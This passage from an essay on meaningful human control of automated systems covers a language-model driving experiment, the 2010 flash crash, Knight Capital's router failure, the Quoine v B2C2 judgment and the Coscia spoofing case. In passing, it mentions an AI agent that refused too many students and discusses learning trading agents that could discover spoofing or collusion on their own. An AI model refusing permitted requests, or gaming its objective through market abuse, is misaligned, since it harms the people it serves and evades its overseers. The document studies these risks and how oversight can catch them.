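When there was no limit on how much the model could write, it overtook more often with the approaching car there than without it, although an approaching car is no reason to overtake. Doing so was not necessarily reckless, because the car would still have been 8.5 seconds from a collision during the pass, which is more time than drivers usually leave. The paper describes the 28 runs as strongly aligned with the experts' judgement, but the experts had been asked about an empty lane.

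The effect of length is more troubling, because how much the model may write is irrelevant to whether the car should overtake, yet it changed the result from 0 runs to 28. The long answers also took almost twenty seconds on average, and the approaching car would have passed by then.

In the last experiment, another car was always approaching. The experimenters varied five factors in 120 combinations and used a logistic regression to estimate how each factor affected the chance of overtaking, with the others held constant. In the baseline case, the approaching car was 1.7 seconds from a collision, nobody was behind, the passenger was not in a hurry, the car had been following the cyclist for 12 seconds, and the model could write at any length.

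| Change from the starting case | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| 8.5 seconds to a collision | 74.3% |
| Another car behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Only a few sentences of explanation | 0.2% |

The model responded sensibly to the size of the gap. The time spent behind the cyclist had no clear effect, although it bothers both the cyclist and the driver and had triggered the overtaking in the earlier simulation. Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry made it less likely to overtake, which surprised the experimenters. A hurry may be a poor reason to break the law, but it doesn't favor staying behind the cyclist. A car behind made overtaking more likely here but less likely on the empty road, and it is hard to think of a consideration that would explain both results.

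### Is such a car under human control?

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the car must respond to the relevant human reasons, so it matters whose reasons the designers left out. Neither the trigger nor the scoring formula includes an oncoming driver. Double lines often mark places where drivers can't see far ahead, so the oncoming driver they protect may be out of sight when the car decides that the lane is empty. The software avoids vehicles it detects, but Suryana and colleagues admit that their thresholds do not capture how people judge visibility on a hilly road.

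The people included have fixed reasons. The driver's score starts to fall after ten seconds whether she is on her way to hospital or enjoying the view. The car would still overtake if she stopped being in a hurry, so it is tracking the designers' estimate of what a typical driver wants rather than her own reasons. That can still be human control, but it belongs to the designers, and a manufacturer should not tell the passenger that the car responds to her.

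A language model could in principle do better, because the passenger can tell it that she is in a hurry. In *CARE-Drive* this information changed the model's decisions, but in the wrong direction. Tracking therefore requires a system to count a fact in favour of the right option, and by roughly the right amount, rather than merely respond to it.

A model that cites a reason may not be responding to it. All 360 explanations the experimenters checked acknowledged that crossing the line was illegal, even when the model went on to cross it. This does not prove that the model ignored the law, since a driver can also know the law and decide to break it. But the acknowledgement is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. The experimenters could have tested for that influence by describing the same road with a broken line, which permits overtaking, and comparing the results.

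They could also have removed the thirteen reasons one at a time. Because the model always received all of them or none, the experiment shows that the policy as a whole changed the model's decisions, but not which reasons did so. Permission to weigh the law against other things may have had more effect than anything in the policy about cyclists.

One proposition accompanying Suryana's thesis is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". His two approaches fall short in different ways. An engineer using the scoring formula can at least say which weights she chose and show how they led the car to overtake. The person who wrote the prompt for GPT-4.1 could explain why she included each reason, but not why asking for a shorter answer kept the car behind the cyclist.

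## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

The programs behind the 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure were much easier to explain than GPT-4.1, and both did exactly what their code told them to do. On 6 May 2010, a program that sold futures at a fixed share of recent trading volume helped to set off the flash crash, in which American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value and regained most of it in little more than half an hour. Over 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones bought and sold shares that Knight Capital, a large American broker, did not want. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on them.

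### A rule with no price in it

The seller on 6 May was a mutual fund company that wanted to protect its large portfolio of shares against a fall in prices. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so someone who has sold E-minis gains when the index falls.

The main official account is a joint report released on 30 September 2010 by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists it with the staffs' earlier findings. The staffs did not name the seller, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* mentions widespread reports that it was Waddell & Reed.

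The company used a program set to sell, each minute, 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the minute before, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. The sale took about twenty minutes. According to the joint report, the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

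A rule that ties the pace of selling to trading volume makes sense on most days because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a large sale moves the price less. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, even though nobody new wants to own them.

A simplified calculation shows how the rule can feed on itself. Suppose that other people trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and that each contract the program sells changes hands a times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells sₜ contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

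sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 (B + a·sₜ)

The program's sales depend on a, the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, and B, the number of other contracts traded each minute. If a is below about 11, sales settle at 0.09B / (1 − 0.09a) contracts a minute. When B is 20,000, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute if each changes hands once, 3,300 if each changes hands five times, and 18,000 if each changes hands ten times. If a is above about 11, sales grow without limit.

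The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute, so its sales never grew out of control like this. But some of the feedback did occur. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute and hold very little, first bought from the program, then began selling to one another. The regulators' staff found that in fourteen seconds these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

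### Traders who behaved as usual

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had all worked for or with the CFTC or the Federal Reserve, wrote the most detailed study of these traders, *The Flash Crash*. They examined every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, which involved more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small, then classified the sixteen most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

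The sixteen high-frequency trading accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts without exceeding their own limits, which they kept to. Shortly before the fall ended, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further.

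Kirilenko and colleagues also compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price. As prices fell, the relation hardly changed for the high-frequency traders, but it did change for the market makers. The high-frequency traders' share of trading was 29% on 6 May, down from 34% on the three days before, but total volume had more than doubled, so they traded at least two-thirds more contracts.

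The slides for an early version of *The Flash Crash* cite a survey from June 2010 in which over 80% of American retail advisers blamed the volatility on the day of the crash mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. The same slides state that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, since they traded as they had on the previous days.

That defence is weaker than it looks, because a driver who keeps to her usual speed when fog comes down has not changed her behaviour either. If the programs bought and sold in a collapsing market as they had on Monday, they were not responding to the collapse as a reason to act differently. Their owners had no duty to respond, however, since the E-mini market did not oblige any trader to keep buying when others stopped.

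### Five seconds

By 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Sales of 1,100 contracts had just lowered the price by 12.75 points in half a second. The exchange's software then stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

The software was designed to detect a chain reaction of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a series of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 points, the exchange suspends trading. People and programs can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade takes place until an auction sets a new opening price. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, was satisfied that its automatic controls had operated as designed. When trading resumed, buyers were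 offering 1,056.50, and the price then rose by more than 40 points, according to CME Group's testimony that month.

The five-second pause helped because buy orders could accumulate before anybody sold into them. This did not require anyone to understand why the market had collapsed, which hardly anyone can work out in five seconds. People at the exchange had done the reasoning earlier, when they decided what kind of fall should stop trading. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if important news broke. People need time to read such news and form a view.

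Some individual shares fell further. Many firms' trading programs had shut down automatically when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could find out what was happening. This was prudent for each firm, but it left almost no buyers for the remaining sell orders, and some shares sold for a cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but they did not cancel trades below that threshold, such as a sale at a 55% loss.

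### Disputed causes

CME Group objected to the regulators' focus on one sale. It pointed out that the seller had a genuine reason to hedge, and that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of those traded during the sale.

The 9% figure is weak evidence because 9% was the program's target. Total volume is also a poor comparison because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Kirilenko and colleagues provide a better one, the net sales of investors who were building up or reducing large positions. While prices were falling, these investors sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought. The program sold about 35,000 in the same minutes. Without it, purchases and sales by the other investors in this group would have roughly balanced, assuming they had acted the same way. The regulators acknowledged that the market was already unsettled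 that afternoon, but the program's sale was large relative to the group's net sales.

Other researchers emphasise different parts of the day. Easley, Lopez and O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, the traders who normally stood ready to buy and sell were at unusual risk of losing to better-informed traders. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Nanex, a market data firm, denied that the large seller had ever pushed the price down by selling to waiting buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available. These accounts are mostly compatible, apart from the dispute over the seller's orders.

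In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders he did not intend to carry out, to make it look as if more people wanted to sell than really did. The CFTC alleged that his program had done this for over two hours before the crash. He originally faced 22 charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, according to Dechert (2020), the law firm that represented him. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes this leniency to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats.

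The evidence that Sarao cheated is much stronger than the evidence that he caused the crash. In the CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* (2016), its director of enforcement accused him of distorting E-mini prices "time and time again over a period of years". The E-mini had only one flash crash on this scale in those years, so his spoofing was evidently not enough to cause one by itself. It may still have contributed to the crash on a day when buyers were scarce.

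The joint report did not mention him. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected his spoofing, because their data covered only orders that led to trades, and a spoofer tries to avoid trading on his false orders.

### Was the crash anybody's decision?

Every important decision that day was explicable, meaning that someone could give reasons for it that others could assess. The fund company wanted to protect its portfolio. High-frequency traders limited their holdings so that a sudden fall could not ruin them, and other firms switched off their programs out of caution. Even Sarao's reason was easy to understand, although it was a bad one. But nobody wanted or decided that shares in sound companies should trade for a cent.

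Some of the decisions were still poor. Whoever chose the fund company's rule had good reason to expect that selling so much without a price limit would depress the price, especially if the company had once spread a similar sale over five hours. It would be fair to blame that person for careless selling, but much less fair to blame them for the whole crash, which also depended on limits and cut-offs that other firms had chosen and kept private.

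Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone able to understand the system. A carmaker may have had someone who understood the car, but competing firms write their trading programs separately and keep them secret, so no designer could have understood the whole market. The AI agent that declined too many students had a similar fault, since each refusal was sound but the overall pattern was not. Its owner could review a week's refusals and correct the agent, whereas only exchanges and regulators can review and correct a market. After the flash crash, they introduced trading pauses for individual shares, which they could do without settling who was to blame.

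### Knight's eighth server

Knight alone owned the whole system, so responsibility should have been easier to trace. The company accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split orders from other parts of the firm into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure back nine years.

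| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order. Nobody tested Power Peg again. |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. |
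| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system began sending staff emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened. Orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop. |

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, including many shares it did not own. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

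The missing counter had made Power Peg responsive to customers' reasons, since a customer who orders 500 shares has no reason to want more once she has them. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. As with the Tesla in Key Largo, the system had the relevant information but did not act on it.

### Forty-five minutes with the power to stop

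Senior staff noticed a problem almost as soon as the market opened, when they saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares had come from.

The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers as well.

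The staff reasonably suspected the new code, because the system failed on the morning the firm started using it. They could change the router's behaviour but did not know what their change would do, and they made the failure worse.

It is therefore largely true that Knight's staff had the power to stop the system but did not understand it in time. However, they could have justified disconnecting the router without understanding the fault, just by knowing that the position was far beyond its limit and still growing. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such incidents and should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

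Disconnecting the router, which handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, would have made customers with genuine orders wait. This may help to explain the delay. Somebody should have weighed that disruption against the danger before the market opened. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, far more than a short interruption was likely to cost.

The 97 emails are harder to judge. They named the old function and arrived up to an hour and a half before the market opened, so the recipients were arguably in a position to understand. But Knight had not designed them as warnings, and staff generally did not read them. Knight had information that nobody was responsible for reading, much as Tesla had records of George McGee's inattention.

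### The market access rule

The SEC punished Knight for breaking the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule treats brokers as gatekeepers to the exchanges. A broker must:

- have controls that block orders which would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a limit on credit or capital set in advance
- block orders that are obviously mistaken in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates
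- describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year
- have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The most important controls in an emergency are those that act before an order leaves the firm, because a person who reviews trades afterwards is too late to prevent them. Knight had many checks at earlier stages but no adequate check at the point where its router sent orders to the market. For instance, Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

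The annual certificate is meant to give one senior person a reason to find out whether the controls work. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that said only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and did not notice the mistake. Eight senior employees had signed reports with a similar error. They all believed that Knight complied. The chief executive must have known that the signature carried responsibility, but was wrong about the controls, so the certificate met only half of the tracing condition.

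Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected that fault but did not consider more broadly what would stop other mistaken orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss, which had already given every broker a motive to check its servers. Whereas prosecutors in Arizona charged only the operator of the Uber car, the SEC held the firm responsible rather than the technician. It faulted Knight for not having anyone check the installation, a simple precaution that could have prevented the failure.

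The rule would not have prevented the sale on 6 May, because it covers shares and the fund company was selling futures. A version that covered futures would not have prevented it either, because the rule is designed to catch orders that nobody meant to send or that the sender cannot afford. The company meant to sell every contract, and each order on its own could have looked normal.

### Time to think or a switch to press

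A price movement triggers a trading pause automatically, and people can then use the time to think. An ordinary kill switch also stops trading, but someone must first decide to use it.

The longest pauses cover the whole stock market. American markets adopted them after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. Connault explains in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* that they were meant to give people a better "opportunity to assess information". Before 2020 they had been triggered only once, in 1997, so they played no part on 6 May 2010. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread and talks between oil producers broke down, 7% falls in the S&P 500 halted trading four times, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020). Each halt lasted fifteen minutes, long enough to read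 the news and talk to a colleague.

The right length for a trading pause depends on what has gone wrong. FIA, a trade association for the futures industry, lists mistaken orders, large aggressive orders and feedback loops among the events that such controls should contain. A feedback loop may need only a brief interruption, as in the E-mini. People need longer to judge whether a company is worth less than it was yesterday, but pausing too often delays everyone with a good reason to trade.

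A pause triggered by a fall in the whole market would not have helped Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts. Knight needed a way to stop its own orders. A kill switch does this at once, although it leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought and sold. EU rules require trading firms to have one. But the person in charge of it may see an unfamiliar number on a screen and delay using the switch, hoping that a colleague will soon explain the number.

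Software can operate the switch instead. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, stopping trading if losses passed a limit, but it had not done the same for the router. Automatic switches can also be dangerous. On 6 May, many firms' programs shut down at the same time and left individual shares without buyers. An exchange's pause avoids this by stopping the sellers too.

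For a fault inside one firm, though, the case for an automatic stop is strong, provided the limit is high enough to avoid frequent needless stops. Staff can then take their time deciding when to restart, because no more orders are going out. If the router had stopped when the account passed $2 million, Knight's technicians could have spent the rest of the morning looking for the eighth server.

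## Quoine v B2C2 and whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Knight lost money through a fault in its own software. In April 2017, a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore cost two customers heavily and gave a third a windfall. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, and the third customer sued. The judges had to decide what a trader knows about a contract that two programs made around midnight, when nobody was watching.

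The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading judgment on this question. The court decided it four to one, with Lord Mance dissenting.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran the exchange, where customers could swap one cryptocurrency for another. It also made about 98% of the market-making trades there. Its program read prices on other exchanges and used them to place orders.

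On 13 April, Quoine changed the login passwords for several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no error message because the setting for those messages was off. Over the next six days, customers used up the remaining orders.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually checked whether borrowers could repay by calculating what it would cost them to buy the ether back at the prices then on offer. By the night of 19 April hardly any orders were left, and the calculated cost was enormous. The software therefore classed both customers as unable to repay and began buying ether for them at the best available price. Like the fund company's program in the flash crash, it had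 no price limit. It also did not check whether the borrowers could pay for these purchases. Pulsar owned about 13.5 bitcoin, and the software sold about 3,000 on its behalf.

The best available price came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from the twenty best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written nearly all of it, realised that the program would fail if there were ever too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The market rate on 19 April was about 0.04 bitcoin.

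The programs made thirteen trades at 10 bitcoin per ether or a fraction less, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Boonen emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day.

### Mistakes that the other side knows about

Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. In March it had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to customers' attention. Quoine therefore had to rely on the general law of mistake.

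People are normally bound by a bad bargain, even if they made it because they were wrong about the facts. There is an exception for some mistakes that the other side knows about. Suppose a seller quotes a price per pound when he means a price per piece, and a buyer who knows the trade notices the slip and accepts at once. In Singapore, the seller can escape the contract in either of two ways:

- At common law, the contract is void if the buyer actually knew that the seller was mistaken about a fundamental term. A buyer who shuts his eyes to the obvious counts as knowing.
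- In equity, a more flexible body of law, a court may set the contract aside if a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have known of the mistake and the buyer also behaved unconscionably.

Both rules depend on what a person knew by the time the contract was made, and at midnight on 19 April nobody at B2C2 knew these trades were happening. Taken literally, the rules would protect anyone who traded by program, no matter how obvious the other side's mistake was. The academics Low and Mik, whom the judges quoted, thought this was plainly wrong.

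Quoine asked the judges to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange just before the trades. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because both sides had chosen to trade without meeting and had not bargained for a last look at the terms. According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2019), Quoine had also argued at the trial that the programs were the traders' legal agents. The trial judge refused to personify software that did only what its programmer had told it to, but he accepted a related suggestion that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's.

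### The programmer's knowledge

The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with him. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The majority reasoned that such a program only carries out its programmer's choices, so a court should work backwards from the trade to what the programmer knew. The court should ask whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He need not have foreseen the exact mistake.

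The relevant period runs from when the programmer writes the program to when the contract is formed, and it includes what the person running the program learns in between. If Boonen had heard on 18 April that Quoine's price feed had failed, and had left his program running to profit from the failure, that would have counted against him even though he had written the program innocently. What he realised the morning after the trades does not count.

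B2C2 won on the facts. The trial judge, who heard Boonen testify, accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect his firm in unusual conditions. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and he had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The majority thought his email counted in his favour, because someone who had set a trap was unlikely to have reacted that way when it worked. They also held that the borrowers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine was therefore liable to B2C2 for the proceeds, although B2C2 lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

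### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Lord Mance agreed that there was no mistake about a term, so he looked for a remedy in equity. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He found the answer obvious because Boonen himself had given it at 6.15 in the morning. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that traders who use them do not accept the risk of being bound by a contract that anyone could see resulted from a breakdown.

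He objected that the majority's test leaves out the state of the market at the time, which matters most when people trade face to face. A buyer knows that "per pound" is a slip because he knows what the goods are selling for that day. The majority instead looked at Boonen's state of mind when he set the price, long before anything had gone wrong.

The majority could reply that Quoine caused the failure and could have written a clear right to cancel into its contract. Lord Mance answered that the law of mistake exists for people who have not provided for everything, and that it often doesn't matter who was at fault, since a mouse might have eaten through the cable to Quoine's price program. He would have protected innocent third parties, such as anyone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in the meantime, but nobody had argued that such a buyer prevented the trades from being set aside.

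### Who was doing the reasoning?

The majority looked for the human reasoning at the point when Boonen settled on 10 bitcoin, which was the only time anyone at B2C2 thought about such a trade. He understood his program and knew that he answered for it, so B2C2's side of the trades satisfies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition about as well as any case could. He could also explain his decision in court.

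But a programmer can easily pass the majority's test, because he only has to believe there is some innocent way a person might accept his price. Boonen said the fallback was for times when "the unfathomable actually crystallises", and Lord Mance noted that nothing of the kind had ever happened. A programmer may also do better under the test by thinking less carefully. Boonen succeeded partly because he had not considered in any detail how a trade at 10 bitcoin might come about, which the trial judge found the "most troubling" aspect of the case. A more careful programmer would probably have identified a failure at the exchange as one of the likeliest causes, and would have been in a weaker position in court.

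The standard of what he ought to have known is supposed to prevent this. The majority said that a programmer need not foresee the exact mistake, yet it cleared Boonen partly because he had not foreseen the "perfect storm of events" that led from Quoine's passwords to his fallback price.

Lord Mance's reasonable trader is hypothetical, so his test cannot identify who was reasoning when the trades were made. It is closer to a test of tracking. The buyers had every reason to refuse the price, but Quoine's software would have bought at 10 bitcoin or at 1,000. The dissent also sensibly relies on judgment after the event, since nobody could have stopped the trades at midnight but people could assess them calmly the next morning.

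It is hard to say how far a price must be from the market rate to count as an obvious mistake. Nobody can doubt it at 250 times the market rate, but traders would argue about one and a half times. Prices can also become absurd without any breakdown, as they did in the flash crash. An exchange that publishes a cancellation threshold in advance avoids most of these arguments.

The two approaches seem suited to different questions. The majority were right to look at Boonen to decide whether anyone at B2C2 did something wrong, and right that he had done nothing wrong. The dissent is more convincing on whether B2C2 had a good claim to keep 3,092 bitcoin for 12 bitcoin's worth of ether, because a person can be blameless and still have no such claim.

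### Reading intent from a program's design

Boonen risked only money, but Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, went to prison because his programs were evidence of his intentions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) describes him as the first trader convicted under the US ban on spoofing, the practice to which Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty. The law defines spoofing as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone trades on it, so prosecutors had to prove what Coscia intended when he placed each order.

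The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described Coscia's method when it upheld his conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). In one round of trading, he offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at rising prices, so that demand appeared to be growing, and someone bought his five contracts. The program then did the reverse, offering 184 contracts for sale at falling prices until he could buy five back at a lower price, and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks in 2011, he repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

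Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have traded on them, and pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The judges rejected this defence because of how he had designed his programs. The programs cancelled the large orders after a short time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as someone began to fill one, or once the small order was complete. Each of these rules helped him avoid trading on the large orders. A trader may legally place an order that cancels itself if nobody fills it at once, but that trader still hopes it will be filled.

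The trading record was consistent with the design. On the Chicago exchange, other traders filled 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". When investigators asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he said, "That's just how it was programmed."

That answer failed because he had ordered the program himself. Park wrote the code, but Coscia had decided its purpose, so the jury had to judge Coscia's intent. This suggests that "the programmer" in *Quoine* should include whoever sets a program's purpose. The two cases are otherwise fairly consistent, although one was criminal and the other civil. In each, the judges examined a feature of the program and considered why a person would want it. Boonen's fallback price had an honest use, but it is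 hard to think of one for Coscia's cancellation rules.

American courts have since become stricter about spoofing. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* reports an August 2025 decision against three former JPMorgan traders, who had argued that their false orders did not misrepresent any essential part of the bargain.

### Strategies that nobody chose

Suppose a firm trains a program by reinforcement learning. The program tries different orders in a simulated market and adjusts itself towards whatever earns the most. After enough attempts, it might arrive at Coscia's method even though nobody asked for a decoy. A court that examined the programmer's knowledge would find that she expected the program to seek profit, as every trader does. If the court examined the program's design, it would find a very large set of numerical weights and no cancellation rules.

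Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) consider such trading agents in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) argue that self-learning programs could discover old and new forms of market abuse on their own. Market abuse law relies on concepts such as intent and causation, which may not work when no human chose the strategy and nobody can fully explain it. Azzutti and Stiehl acknowledge that most trading systems in 2021 still combined human and machine decisions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) provide some evidence of the risk in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They found that simulated AI traders could learn to keep profits at collusive levels without any agreement or communication.

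The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own", and the majority confined their rule to deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up the remaining cases and defines a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. This definition does not quite capture why Boonen's knowledge mattered. The majority's argument depends on a person having chosen the output, or at least the rule that produced it, and a learning program can break that connection whether or not it is deterministic. The model that sold the bakery shares could be deterministic in this sense, since the analyst can repeat the calculation and get the same score, yet nobody chose to sell bakeries. A program that picks the timing of its orders at random is not deterministic,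 but its author may understand it perfectly well.

Lord Mance's test works better for learning programs because it does not depend on how a program works. It would catch a learned strategy that produced a price 250 times too high, but it would probably miss one like Coscia's, in which each trade looks ordinary. One firm that traded with him lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and a reasonable trader looking only at those trades would not have concluded that something had broken down.

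The majority's rule about timing may be more useful here than their rule about programmers. The relevant period runs until the contract is formed, so a firm that notices its program placing decoys and leaves it running can no longer plead ignorance. The pattern may not be hard to notice. A compliance director at one of the exchanges testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate, whereas Coscia had two sizes and two rates. A firm could make the same comparison for its own programs every evening. If it deliberately didn't look, a court might treat that as shutting its eyes to the obvious. The rule still doesn't cover the period before anyone could have noticed, or new forms of abuse that nobody yet knows how to recognise.

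### Replacing intent

In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, a doctoral dissertation on EU law, Azzutti (2024) proposes a definition of manipulation centred on harm. Under this definition, if a program's orders distort prices, it would matter less whether anyone intended them to.

Honest trades can also distort prices. The fund company in the flash crash helped to push prices down, but it really meant to sell. Intent separates such a seller from a manipulator. Requiring proof of intent also protects traders from arbitrary prosecution, which a crime defined only by harm would not do. The Seventh Circuit gave that safeguard as one reason for rejecting Coscia's complaint that the ban on spoofing was too vague.

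This objection is strong against prison sentences but weaker against fines. Azzutti proposes a layered liability framework that includes criminal and administrative liability, and intent could remain essential to criminal liability but not to administrative liability. Fining a firm for a strategy that none of its staff chose can be fair, because the firm chose to release a program that would find its own strategies, and it would otherwise keep the profits. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* similarly argues that EU law fails to make wrongdoers bear the costs of their misconduct, so the market bears them. The SEC's case against Knight shows that liability without intent is workable, because the SEC punished the firm for inadequate controls without having to show that anyone intended the trades.

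Fines deter abuse only if somebody detects it. To improve detection, Azzutti recommends that supervisors concentrate on how programs behave, and that the EU build shared technology for watching several markets at once. Coscia traded on two exchanges, and a program could place decoy orders on one market and take its profit on another. But abuse is hard to identify because innocent behaviour can look much the same. If honest high-frequency traders cancel nearly all their orders, a high cancellation rate is not enough to identify a spoofer, and supervisors will have to investigate many false alarms.

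Finally, he proposes regulating trading programs according to risk, as the EU's AI Act does for AI systems, with requirements that apply throughout a system's life. This abandons the principle that financial rules should be neutral between technologies. Two firms could place identical orders but have different duties because one wrote its strategy by hand and the other trained a model to find it.

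That unequal treatment seems justified. A regulator can ask the author of a handwritten rule what it is for, as the judges did with Boonen, but cannot get a comparable answer about a learned one. It could instead require the firm to run the model in a simulated market before release, compare how often its large and small orders are filled, and name the person who approved the results, whose knowledge a court could then examine.

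## AI trading agents and the limits of human approval

A firm can name the person who approved a learned trading strategy, but it must also decide what the program may do without her further approval. As of late 2026, most financial firms give AI agents little freedom, especially in live trading. Officials at the Bank of England think this could change quickly and doubt that people can approve everything such agents will do.

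### What firms let AI do in late 2026

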